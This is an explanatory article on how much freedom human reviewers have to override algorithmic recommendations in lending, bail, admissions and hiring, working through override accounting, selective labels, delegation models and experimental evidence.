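# Decision latitude for human reviewers of algorithmic recommendations

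## What decision latitude is and how its value is measured

Decision latitude is the freedom a person has to depart from an algorithm's recommendation before it takes effect. Banks, courts, welfare agencies and universities use statistical models to score cases, and many of them have an employee review the result before acting on it. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, published in *Management Science*, describes the usual arrangement as one in which an algorithm produces a recommendation and a human decision maker accepts, adjusts or rejects it. Organisations differ in how many of those options they allow. The reviewer is the person who makes or confirms the final decision, and an override is a final decision that differs from the recommendation.

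### One application under five arrangements

Suppose a man applies for an $8,000 loan. The lender's model, whose inputs include two missed payments from the past year, estimates a high chance of default and recommends rejection. The model does not take letters as input, but his file contains one explaining that he was in hospital during those two months and has since gone back to work.

With no review, the lender sends the rejection without anyone opening the letter. Under a confirm-only rule, a loan officer opens the file and may read the letter, but she must sign the rejection. If she may adjust within limits, she can move his risk grade by, say, one step, which gets him the loan only if his grade is one step below the cut-off.

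In a fourth arrangement, she can approve the loan only if a supervisor agrees, so every override takes extra time and a second person reviews her judgment. Some child welfare hotlines work this way. In a study of one, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screening workers followed the algorithm less often when the score on their screen was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and studies the fifth arrangement, full authority. At the selective American university in the study, admissions officers see a score from 1 to 10 next to each application, but no score automatically admits or eliminates anyone. A loan officer with full authority would likewise consider the recommended rejection alongside everything else in the file.

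The term comes from research on stress at work. Karasek (1979), in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, defined job decision latitude as a worker's "potential control over his tasks and his conduct during the working day". He measured it with survey questions about decision authority (whether the worker makes decisions and has a say) and intellectual discretion (whether the job takes skill and offers variety). The two correlated at 0.48 in his American data, so he added them into one scale. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) also describes latitude as a combined measure of task control and skill use. Karasek was studying health, and he found that mental strain among the Swedish and American men in his data was associated with the combination of heavy demands and low latitude.

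For reviewers of algorithms, the term is narrower and covers only authority over one kind of decision. The outcome of interest is whether those decisions are right. Two of Karasek's observations still apply. Latitude is *potential* control, so an officer who overrides nothing for a year may still have full latitude. Karasek also found that highly skilled work with little authority was rare, and a trained credit officer who is allowed only to confirm recommendations has that kind of job.

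### Reassessment and information are separate matters

Independent reassessment means that the reviewer forms her own judgment from the case material without relying on the recommendation. Having authority over the decision doesn't guarantee this. An officer with full authority who reads "reject", skims the file and accepts the recommendation has not reassessed the case. An officer who can only confirm recommendations can still reassess a case thoroughly, even though doing so won't change the outcome.

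Researchers can tell the two apart in laboratory studies because they usually ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used this two-step order. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22, which limits how far the results apply to a bank. When an officer sees the file and the recommendation together, nobody knows what she would have decided from the file alone.

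Private information consists of facts relevant to the outcome that the reviewer has and the algorithm lacks, such as the hospital letter. Some of it is soft information, which is hard to record in a data field, like the way the applicant explains the missed payments in an interview. An officer who sees only the model's inputs can do little more than weigh the same facts differently, even with full authority and a careful review.

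The admissions officers had authority, as well as essays and recommendation letters that the models did not use. Lee and colleagues built two equally accurate models whose score bands differed for over 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomised which model's score the officers saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers seem to have based their judgments on the rest of the file. The experiment cannot show whether those judgments were good, since selective admissions has no agreed right answer to check them against.

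### Three comparisons

In lending, decisions can be checked against repayment. Suppose for now that a lender can find out afterwards which of 100 applicants would have repaid. Loan officers working without the model get 70 decisions right. The model's recommendations, carried out unchanged, get 80 right, which is the algorithm-alone benchmark. Officers who see the recommendation and have full authority get 76 right.

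Comparing those officers with officers working alone shows a gain of six, while comparing them with the benchmark shows a loss of four. Both results are correct and come from the same data. The gain is relevant to deciding whether to buy the model, and the loss to deciding whether to let officers override it. A third comparison is between a greater and a smaller degree of latitude. If officers who can only adjust by one grade get 79 decisions right, officers with full authority get three fewer right, though both groups do better than officers working alone.

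In real studies, too, the value of human review depends on whether it is compared with unaided human decisions or with full automation. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* summarises work by Bianchi and Brière on investors whose robo-adviser (a program that recommends when to rebalance a portfolio) left the final decision to them. Investors who used it earned higher returns, but keeping the final decision cost them slightly compared with full automation. By contrast, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the algorithm helped less and the human helped more. A judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit, and chance determined whether the judge saw a risk assessment's recommendation. In the interim data, seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy,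 but following every recommendation would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did.

Complementarity means that the reviewer and algorithm together do better than either does alone. In the loan example, they would need to beat the algorithm's 80 right decisions, not just the officers' 70. This may be uncommon. *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't*, a Neuroscience News article about an MIT study, reports that AI alone outperformed human–AI teams on decision tasks.

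The comparisons also require different study designs. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that an analyst can rerun an algorithm on old cases and list what it would have recommended. But once an officer has decided with the recommendation in front of her, nobody can observe how she would have decided without it, and she may have used impressions that were never recorded. A comparison with the human alone, or with less latitude, therefore needs two sets of cases decided under different arrangements, preferably assigned at random. A comparison with the algorithm alone needs only stored recommendations and outcomes, though the outcomes are harder to obtain.

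### Corrected errors and spoiled recommendations

The officers in the example turned 80 right recommendations into 76 right decisions. The total hides two opposite kinds of override.

| | Officer follows | Officer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right (80) | 71 | 9 spoiled correct recommendations |
| Recommendation wrong (20) | 15 errors left standing | 5 corrected errors |

They overrode 14 times, corrected five errors and spoiled nine correct recommendations, for a net loss of four. A second office that also overrides 14 times, but with nine corrections and five spoiled recommendations, ends at 84 and achieves complementarity. (With loan amounts or interest rates in place of a yes or no, an override can also move a wrong recommendation further from the right value.)

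Experimenters have their own names for the bad cells. Raees and Papangelis use over-reliance for accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance for rejecting correct advice. Studies that record a first answer can go further, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) both work with a pair of ratios:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong advice resisted}}{\text{wrong advice resisted} + \text{wrong advice adopted}}$$

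$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{right advice adopted}}{\text{right advice adopted} + \text{right advice refused}}$$

The counts cover cases in which the person's first answer and the advice conflicted. If a participant's first answer is right and the advice is wrong in ten cases, and the participant keeps the first answer in six of them, their relative self-reliance is 0.6. Both ratios are needed to describe a person, because somebody who adopts every piece of advice scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance. Loan records rarely contain the officer's first answer, so lenders usually have nothing better than the table above, and even that is incomplete.

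### The loan whose repayment nobody sees

Unless the officer overrides the rejection and lends to the man with the hospital letter, the lender never learns whether he would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decisions themselves determine which outcomes are observed.

When a loan officer approves a loan against a recommended rejection, repayment shows whether the override was right, but when she refuses a loan against a recommended approval, there is no outcome to check. D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student consulting on microloans. He could check the cases where the model was stricter than the officers, because the officers had lent the money, but not the cases where the model would have lent and the officers had refused.

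The cases with no observed outcome are often the majority. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 cohort from LendingClub, an American online lending platform. Of the 53,367 loans issued, 8,644 defaulted. Another 337,277 applications, 86% of the total, were rejected and have no repayment record. None of the 180,903 applicants with a recorded score below 660 received a loan. At a German bank in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), 4,000 of 9,780 applicants got credit, and 169 of those defaulted. Lenders can estimate how refused applicants would have behaved with statistical methods known as reject inference, but according to the paper, this bank's data do not identify the quantity the method is supposed to correct for. Missing outcomes also affect the models. In bail, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, judges' past decisions hide some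 of the outcomes that risk assessments are meant to predict.

How much uncertainty this leaves can be worked out. Suppose officers refuse 10 in every 100 applicants whom the model would have approved. If all ten would have repaid, the model beats the officers by ten decisions on those cases, and if all ten would have defaulted, it loses by ten. The records cannot narrow that 20-point band. D'Amour gives its width in general as

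$$(1+\ell)\times \Pr(\text{officer refuses and model approves}),$$

where $\ell$ is the cost of refusing a good applicant relative to the cost of lending to a bad one. The choice of $\ell$ is partly a choice about whose losses count, since the lender bears the cost of a default and the applicant bears most of the cost of a wrongful refusal.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomisation solves part of the problem. A trial randomly assigns applications to officers who see the recommendation or to officers who do not, so on average both groups have the same share of applicants who would repay. If officers with the recommendation lend to 65 such applicants per 100 applications and the others lend to 62, the first group must have wrongly refused three fewer, even though the total who would repay is unknown. Defaults are visible in both groups, so the difference in error rates can be calculated.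 This assumes that an applicant's behaviour depends only on the decision, not on whether the officer saw a recommendation. The method can compare any two arrangements in which people decide, including two degrees of latitude. It cannot give an exact comparison with the algorithm deciding alone, because the algorithm decides no cases in the trial. For that comparison, the data from both groups only narrow the band of possible values.

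### What an override rate can and cannot show

Override rates are much easier to collect than outcomes, but they are not conclusive evidence of bias in reviewers. A low rate may be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation even when the case material shows it is wrong. A high rate may be a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a recommendation even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Early experiments found this aversion in people who had watched an algorithm make a mistake.

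Both definitions depend on who was right, which an override rate doesn't measure. Officers who override 2% of recommendations may be approving the rest without checking them, or the model may be very good and the officers may have reached the same answers independently. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) excludes cases without initial disagreement from its measures of appropriate reliance because agreement in those cases does not clearly show reliance on the system. Officers who override 30% may be stubborn, the model may be poor, or the officers may often find evidence the model lacked, such as a hospital letter.

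Unlike most override statistics, the Dane County trial includes a baseline. The judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 284 of 943 cases (30.1%) when the judge did not see the recommendation, and in 232 of 948 (24.5%) when the judge did. This suggests that the judge often disagreed with the algorithm to begin with and moved about 5.6 percentage points towards it, though the 24.5% alone could be mistaken for aversion. The movement does not prove automation bias, because Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant accompanying change in accuracy. A lender can get the same baseline only by having officers decide some applications without the recommendation.

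## Theory of when an override should improve a decision

In the example of 100 loan applications, the officers overturned 5 of 20 wrong recommendations and 9 of 80 right ones. Write $e$ for the algorithm's error rate, $h$ for the share of wrong recommendations a reviewer overturns, and $f$ for the share of right ones she overturns. With only two possible decisions, overturning a wrong recommendation always adds a right decision and overturning a right one always removes one. Overrides therefore change accuracy by

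$$eh-(1-e)f.$$

For those officers $e=0.2$, $h=0.25$ and $f=0.1125$, which gives $0.05-0.09=-0.04$, the loss of four decisions per hundred.

### The same reviewer with a better algorithm

A more discerning reviewer, given 1,000 cases, might overturn half of the wrong recommendations and a tenth of the right ones.

| | Algorithm wrong in 20% of cases | Algorithm wrong in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
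| Errors fixed | 100 of 200 | 50 of 100 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 80 of 800 | 90 of 900 |
| Net change | +20 | −40 |
| Final accuracy | 82% | 86% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. With the better algorithm, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to override by mistake. Final accuracy still rises from 82% to 86%, but the better algorithm alone would have reached 90%.

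Her overrides improve decisions only while the algorithm's error rate $e$ is above $f/(h+f)$, which for her is one in six. This is the same as requiring that more than half of her overrides be right. With the weaker algorithm, 100 of her 180 overrides are right, but with the better one only 50 of 140 are. Her override rate drops from 18% to 14%, so a manager watching that rate would miss the change from gain to loss. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme case. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third they override.

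The table holds $h$ and $f$ constant as the algorithm improves, but they may change. A new credit model that takes hospital records as input would remove the errors that officers used to catch by reading letters, so $h$ would fall. An officer who knows the new model is better might also override less often, which would lower $f$. A lender that replaces its model has to measure both again.

It also helps to know why $h$ is low. Suppose an officer working alone would disagree with 70% of the wrong recommendations, and she keeps her own judgment in five out of seven of those cases (a relative self-reliance of about 0.71). Then $h$ is 0.5. Teaching her to keep her own judgment every time could raise $h$ to 0.7, but to raise it further, she would need to reassess cases better or have more information.

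When nobody recorded a first answer, a control group can provide the baseline, as in the Dane County trial. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes this comparison case by case. If 60% of the control group disagree with a recommendation but only 40% of the advised group do, the advice has reduced potential disagreement by a third. This method requires several people to decide the same case, which lenders seldom arrange.

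### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, and lenders don't. Suppose a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default loses $4,000. If an applicant the model rejected has a probability $q$ of repaying, approving him is worth

$$1{,}000\,q-4{,}000\,(1-q),$$

which is positive only when $q$ is above 80%. An officer who approves ten rejected applicants and sees seven of them repay has corrected seven errors and spoiled three right recommendations. Her accuracy is up by four decisions and the lender is down $5,000.

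Overrides in the other direction can lower accuracy while saving money. If the reviewer refuses ten applicants whom the model would have approved, and seven of them would have repaid, she makes four fewer correct decisions than the model but saves the lender $5,000. A lender should therefore track the two kinds of override separately, though selective labels will leave most results of these refusals unknown, because the lender usually can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

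The break-even rate also means that some of the errors in $e$ are ones no reviewer should try to fix. At these prices, the lender should refuse an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying, but seven out of ten such applicants would have repaid, so their refusals count as errors in hindsight.

Weak private information can justify an override near the cut-off, but the officer needs stronger evidence further from it. Suppose the model gives the man with the hospital letter a 70% chance of repaying, or odds of 7 to 3. The officer needs odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, to approve him, so the letter has to multiply the odds by about 1.7. Suppose also that, among people with similar records, such letters turn up in the files of 6% of applicants who repay and 3% of those who default. The letter then doubles the odds and raises his chance to about 82%, so she should approve him. If the model had given him a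 50% chance, the same letter would have raised it to only 67%, and she should refuse.

The 80% break-even rate is based only on the lender's money. If the lender also counted a $1,000 harm to each good applicant it refuses, the rate would fall to 67%.

### Delegation and the reviewer's own interests

So far we have assumed that the officer wants what the lender wants. Economists study cases where she doesn't as problems of delegation, and the standard model comes from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A boss who knows little about a proposal will usually approve it, because an alternative she picked herself could easily be worse. Her subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

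An officer who has full decision latitude but hasn't read the file is like an uninformed boss. She has formal authority, but whoever built the model has real authority. A supervisor who has to sign off on every override can also lose real authority, because if she has too many files she approves whatever she is sent. Aghion and Tirole list this kind of overload among the factors that shift real authority downwards.

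One argument for delegating a decision is that it encourages effort. A subordinate works to find out which of several projects is good. If the boss can overrule him whenever she is informed, some of that work is wasted, so he does less of it. Giving him the decision makes the work worthwhile. But it also creates an agency problem, because the boss loses control and the subordinate will choose the project he likes best. A loan officer, for example, might prefer the loan that earns her a commission, or the decision that takes less paperwork.

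Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, replace the boss's own investigation with an AI. The AI finds the organisation's best option with probability $m$ and otherwise finds nothing. The person finds out what the options are worth with probability $x$, which depends on effort. The person's favourite option is worth a fraction $\alpha$ of the best one to the organisation. Setting the value of the best option at 1, the organisation can expect

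$$\text{AI has authority: } m+(1-m)\,x_{A}\,\alpha$$

$$\text{person has authority: } x_{H}\,\alpha+(1-x_{H})\,m$$

Under AI authority, the person's choice counts only when the AI finds nothing, while under human authority, the AI's choice counts only when the person finds nothing. The person's effort is at least as high under human authority as under AI authority ($x_H \ge x_A$).

Take $m=0.5$, and suppose the person's chance of learning the facts is 0.4 under AI authority and 0.7 under human authority. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, human authority is worth 0.78 and AI authority 0.68. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, human authority is worth 0.57 and AI authority 0.62, so the AI should decide. If her effort were the same under both arrangements, AI authority would be worth $mx(1-\alpha)$ more for any $\alpha$ below 1. Her extra effort is therefore the only reason in this model to give her latitude. Athey and colleagues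 also show that AI authority is always better once $m$ reaches $\alpha$.

A better AI reduces the person's effort under either arrangement, because she expects it to have the answer more often. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's model of reviewer effort rests on the same trade-off between AI quality and human effort. Sometimes the organisation loses more from the reduced effort than it gains from the AI's accuracy, and would do better with a less reliable system. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards options the person dislikes so that she works harder to avoid them.

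The basic version assumes that the AI either finds the best option or makes no recommendation. Since it never recommends a mistake, an informed person who overrides it does so purely to serve her own interests. This assumption is awkward for credit, where models score nearly everyone and don't identify which scores are wrong. The basic version is a fair argument for giving officers the applications that a model cannot score, but it doesn't cover cases like the hospital letter. Athey and colleagues address such cases in an extension where the AI sometimes recommends an inferior option. An informed person can then improve on a bad recommendation, even while pursuing her own interests, provided they are close enough to the organisation's.

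Delegation is efficient only when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently similar, a result that *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) traces to Dessein (2002). This condition is general, but how similar the preferences must be depends on the case. Pay could bring the preferences closer. Aghion and Tirole's basic model rules this out by assuming that the agent doesn't respond to monetary incentives, though they also show how to relax the assumption. A lender can pay loan officers according to repayment, but it sees repayment only on loans they approved, so a bonus for low defaults also rewards them for refusing good applicants.

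Withdrawing authority can also reduce what the boss learns. In the same model, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from the boss's withholds information if she can overrule him, because a better-informed boss would overrule him more often. If the decision is his, he gains from sharing what he knows. Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without approval and the boss can reverse him afterwards at some loss to herself. She then steps in only when a lot is at stake, and his initiative and her loss of control are both greater than under prior approval but smaller than under full delegation.

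### A recommendation that changes the price of a mistake

A loan officer can share the lender's interests completely and still follow a recommendation she believes is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, explain this by assuming that she faces a personal penalty when an override fails. If a loan she approved defaults, she can point to the model if it recommended approval, but she may face an audit if she overrode it.

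Let $G$ be the profit on a repaid loan, $L$ the loss on a default, and $P$ the officer's personal penalty for a default that follows an override. She approves a rejected applicant only if his chance of repaying is above

$$\frac{L+P}{G+L+P}.$$

Without a penalty this is the 80% from before. With a penalty she feels as keenly as a $5,000 loss, it is 90%.

Suppose a reviewer thinks, from the file alone, that a loan applicant has a 92% chance of repaying. She sees the algorithm's recommendation to reject, takes it as evidence, and lowers her estimate to 85%. She should still approve the loan, because at 85% it has an expected profit of $250. But the recommendation has also raised the chance of repayment she requires to 90%, so she refuses, and the lender loses the benefit of what she knew about the applicant.

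The penalty need not come from a manager. McLaughlin and Spiess show that ordinary loss aversion produces the same behaviour if people treat the recommended action as their reference point. An officer who feels losses 2.25 times as strongly as gains acts as though $P$ were $5,000 in this example. The penalty is also likely to be smaller for overriding towards refusal. When an officer refuses someone the model would have approved, nobody learns whether that person would have repaid, so nobody blames her. The theory therefore predicts that officers will override towards refusal more readily than towards approval.

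In the model, officers follow recommendations more as the penalty grows, and in the limit they depart from one only when they are certain. The organisation's losses never fall as the penalty rises. In some settings, any recommendation does worse than none. This can't happen without a penalty, because an officer who understands the recommendation can always give it the weight it deserves.

The best recommendation also differs from the best automatic decision. McLaughlin and Spiess work through an example in which the officer and the algorithm each hold an independent signal between 0 and 1, and the loan defaults if the two add up to 1 or more. With the costs used here, an algorithm deciding alone should refuse whenever its signal is above 0.2. If it instead advises an officer who faces no penalty for approving against its recommendation, it should recommend refusal only above 0.5, because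 that threshold gives her the most information about the signal she can't see. If she does face a penalty, it should recommend refusal even less often. The algorithm can also give no recommendation when its signal is in the middle range. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that with this option, and no penalty when the algorithm gives no recommendation, some way of issuing recommendations does at least as well as the better of officer and algorithm alone. This does not guarantee complementarity in the strict sense, because the result may only match the better of the two.

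The conclusion that the penalty does harm depends on the officer and lender agreeing about everything else. Suppose a commission makes the officer value a good loan at $2,000, twice what the lender earns on it. She would then approve rejected applicants with as little as a 67% chance of repaying, which is too lenient. A $4,000 penalty raises her cutoff back to exactly 80%. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge this possibility, so a lender should look at how it pays its officers before it stops auditing overrides.

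They also consider a burden that comes with every override, right or wrong, such as filling out a form or getting a supervisor's signature. If this burden is as bad for the reviewer as losing $400, she approves a rejected applicant only when the chance of repayment is at least 88%. If it is worse than losing $1,000, she never approves a rejected applicant, even one she knows will repay. A penalty only for mistaken overrides would not stop her from approving that applicant.

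A later experiment supports part of this. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, had online participants make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions and randomly varied which algorithm advised them. The most successful algorithm was designed for people who follow advice only when they are unsure. Participants who used it outperformed both unaided participants and the best algorithm working alone. This result is uncommon. A review cited in the paper found 53 articles that reported results for unaided humans, the algorithm alone and assisted humans, and assisted humans did best in only 16. The experiment supports designing recommendations around how reviewers respond to them, but it has little bearing on the effect of audits or blame because the participants were not answerable to an employer.

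### A limited number of exceptions

The arguments so far treat each override separately, but in many public services an exception made today leaves less room for one tomorrow. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models an official who may make $K$ overrides over $T$ periods. In each period, two households compete for one place, and the default rule gives it to the more vulnerable household. Sometimes the other household would benefit more, and the official can see by how much.

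She should use an exception when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping it. With $\tau$ periods left, counting the present one, and $k$ exceptions in hand, that value is

$$V(\tau-1,k)-V(\tau-1,k-1),$$

where $V$ is the total welfare she can expect from that point on.

Suppose an official can override the default once in two weeks. In half of all weeks the default is the best choice, and in the rest an override gains 2 or 10 points with equal chance. An override saved for the last week is worth 3 points on average, so in the first week she should pass up a gain of 2 but take a gain of 10. If the possible gains are 5 and 7 instead, the average is still 3, so she should take either. Multiplying every gain by 1,000 does not change when she should override. Pokharel and colleagues prove for a broad class of distributions that how often the official overrides depends on the shape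 of the distribution of gains, not on their overall size. She should wait when some gains are very large but rare, and override routinely when gains are fairly uniform.

Pokharel and colleagues compare the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in the scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers had no algorithm. The researchers later fitted a small decision tree to the placements, using 34 facts about each household, and counted a placement as an override when it differed from the tree's prediction.

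Overrides varied with the supply of places. When exits from transitional housing in the previous week were one standard deviation higher (4.4 more), the odds that a caseworker overrode the prediction to move a household down to shelter were 19% lower. The odds of an override up to transitional housing were 10% higher, but this estimate was only marginally significant. More exits from shelter were associated with more moves down and fewer moves up. The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and lower in November, December and June than in October, when the federal fiscal year begins.

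The supply pattern fits the model, but as Pokharel and colleagues say, it would also fit almost any account in which officials respond to scarcity. The calendar pattern is weaker evidence. Households that wait over a weekend may be in worse shape by Monday, which could increase overrides even if officials aren't rationing them. The model also rarely predicts that officials will use more overrides early on. In the two-period calculations, the official overrode more in the first period than in the second in only one example, where the gains from overriding barely varied. The records also don't measure the gain from an override, so they can't show whether these overrides helped anyone. And since the tree used only 34 facts, some of the "overrides" may be ordinary placements that it failed to predict.

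The model also assumes that a decision improves whenever total welfare rises, which an agency might dispute. Every override in the model raises total welfare by passing over the more vulnerable household. An agency committed to its priority rule would see this as a principal-agent problem, with the reviewer pursuing a different goal from the agency's, rather than as a gain.

Its other strong assumption is that the official can see the size of each gain. If the reviewer with 1,000 cases could make only 90 overrides with the weaker algorithm instead of 180, and couldn't tell her good overrides from her bad ones, she would fix about 50 errors and spoil about 40 right recommendations. Her net gain would fall from 20 to 10. With the better algorithm, halving her 140 overrides would cut her net loss from 40 to 20. A limit set by design can do better than this only if she knows which of her overrides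 are most likely to be right.

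## Controlled experiments on adjusting and overriding recommendations

### The right to adjust

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested the effect of decision latitude by giving it to some people and withholding it from others. The 292 participants were in Switzerland, and about half were students at a technical university. Participants predicted American high school students' percentile ranks on a national maths test, using nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and the number of friends who weren't going to college. Before each block of five students, they chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The two sources gave almost identical recommendations, and Sele and Chugunova told participants that both missed by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

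A randomly chosen group of 108 participants had no latitude, so the recommendation they received became their prediction. The other 184 saw the recommendation already filled in and could change it as much as they liked.

People who could not adjust the model's recommendation chose the model 66% of the time. Those who could adjust it chose the model 7 percentage points more often and were more confident in their predictions, but their predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4.

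These participants changed 63% of the recommendations, but they were less likely to change those with large errors. Sele and Chugunova defined a large error as at least 26 percentiles, which covered the worst quarter of recommendations. Participants adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the rest. They also made smaller adjustments when the error was large, moving those recommendations by 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for the rest.

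This result makes more sense given that participants had the same nine facts as the model and got no feedback. A student who did far better than those facts suggest looks ordinary on paper, so nothing in the profile would prompt anyone to intervene. Participants had full authority but no private information, so they had little to add to the model's prediction. They also showed slight automation bias. They were equally likely to change recommendations from either source, but when they did, they changed the model's by about 0.9 percentiles less.

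The idea that a little latitude makes people more willing to use an algorithm comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018). *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* used the same forecasting task and had participants choose between a model's forecasts and their own. More of them chose the model when they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and the size of the permitted change made little difference. They also forecast better as a result, because more of them used the model instead of relying on their own weaker judgment.

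Sele and Chugunova's participants chose between two equally good sources, so a greater preference for the model couldn't improve accuracy. It could if the alternative were people's own, less accurate forecasts. Suppose 66% of people use the model without latitude and 73% use it with latitude, with errors of 17.4 and 18.0 percentiles as before, and everyone else makes their own forecast. By a rough calculation, latitude then lowers the overall error only if people's own forecasts miss by more than about 24 percentiles. If a lender already requires its officers to consult the model, their greater willingness to use it matters less, but bad adjustments still increase the error.

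### Effort when the model is good

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models the trade-off between AI quality and effort with a recruiter who can either rely on an AI's signal about a candidate or check the candidate herself. Checking always gives her the right answer but costs her effort $C$, on a scale where a right decision is worth 1. She checks only if

$$C \le \Pr(\text{good candidate}\mid\text{AI's signal}) \le 1-C.$$

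Let $C$ be 0.1. If a crude AI leaves the reviewer 85% sure that a candidate is good, she checks and gets every such case right. If a better AI leaves her 92% sure, she skips the check, and 8% of those decisions are wrong. Skipping is sensible for her because 0.92 is more than the $1 - C = 0.90$ she would get by checking, but her employer gets worse decisions with the better AI. A perfect AI would bring accuracy back to 100%, so accuracy in the model falls and then rises as the AI improves.

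The model also implies that algorithm aversion helps, because a recruiter who underrates the AI checks more often. Dell'Acqua points out that this result assumes checking never fails. A recruiter who overrates her own judgment could easily do worse by ignoring a good AI.

To test the model, he hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each read 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had measured each person's maths skills, so he knew the right answer for every candidate, including those the recruiters rejected.

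Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right in about 75% of cases, about 85%, or practically always. He told recruiters how accurate their AI was and gave them feedback on the first 12 applications. The results below cover the last 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The results for each AI combine the average for recruiters without AI with that AI's estimated effect.

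| AI provided | Accuracy of AI alone | Accuracy of recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Better | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Near-perfect | About 100% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than recruiters with the better AI or no AI. They didn't open significantly more sections of the applications, so they seem to have spent the extra time on much the same material.

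The difference in accuracy is much less certain. Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters decided better with the weaker AI, but they were right 75% of the time with it and 74% with the better AI, a gap that could easily be chance ($p\approx0.5$). His stronger evidence is a ten-point score that combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence. The weaker AI raised this score by 0.29 points and the better AI by 0.08, a difference at the edge of statistical significance ($p\approx0.06$). Some of that difference may reflect how confident recruiters felt, since they were right about equally often with either AI.

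Recruiters with the better AI got 74% of decisions right, but they would have got 85% right if they had followed it every time. Recruiters with the weaker AI were only as accurate as that AI alone. On accuracy alone, the firm should let the better AI decide without recruiters. Giving people a worse AI to keep them attentive makes sense only if a person has to decide, and even then this experiment offers weak support for it.

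How often recruiters followed the AI is harder to interpret. Dell'Acqua estimates that they followed the better AI 74% of the time and the weaker one 53%. Because there were only two possible decisions, the follow rate and the accuracy together determine how many errors recruiters overturned. For the better AI, they overturned about half of its errors and a fifth of its correct recommendations, which is believable. By the same calculation, they overturned about 95% of the weaker AI's errors, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time on their own. The follow rate may therefore measure something other than simple agreement.

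Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker AI's benefit. But they gained less than inexperienced recruiters from the near-perfect AI (11 percentage points compared with 17), apparently because they kept overriding it, a habit that is useful when the model is poor. The estimates for the two groups overlap, though, so the experiment can't establish how much experience matters.

### Information the model lacks

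Dell'Acqua asked recruiters to put in effort but gave them no information beyond the application. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the AI lacked, such as the patient's history. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not.

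Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they already knew.

A loan officer who uses a model's score could count the same evidence twice. Suppose she starts out thinking the odds that an applicant will repay are 9 to 1. She then sees two missed payments, which should cut the odds to a third, leaving 3 to 1, or 75%. Next she sees a low score from the model. If the score is low only because of the same missed payments, it adds no information and she should stay at 75%. But if she treats it as independent evidence and cuts the odds to a third again, she ends up at 50%.

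For another applicant, also at 75%, the low score reflects a pattern in thousands of past loans that she couldn't have seen herself. This score should cut the odds to a third, lowering her estimate to 50%. If she gives it too little weight and only halves the odds, her estimate falls only to 60%. She is too pessimistic about one applicant and too optimistic about the other, so telling her to trust the model more, or less, would correct one error and worsen the other. She needs to know how much of the score comes from facts she has already considered.

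Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, it's best to give each case either to the human or to the AI, and rarely to a human who has seen the AI's prediction. For a lender, that would mean fully automating some applications and giving others to officers who don't see the score, instead of letting every officer override every score.

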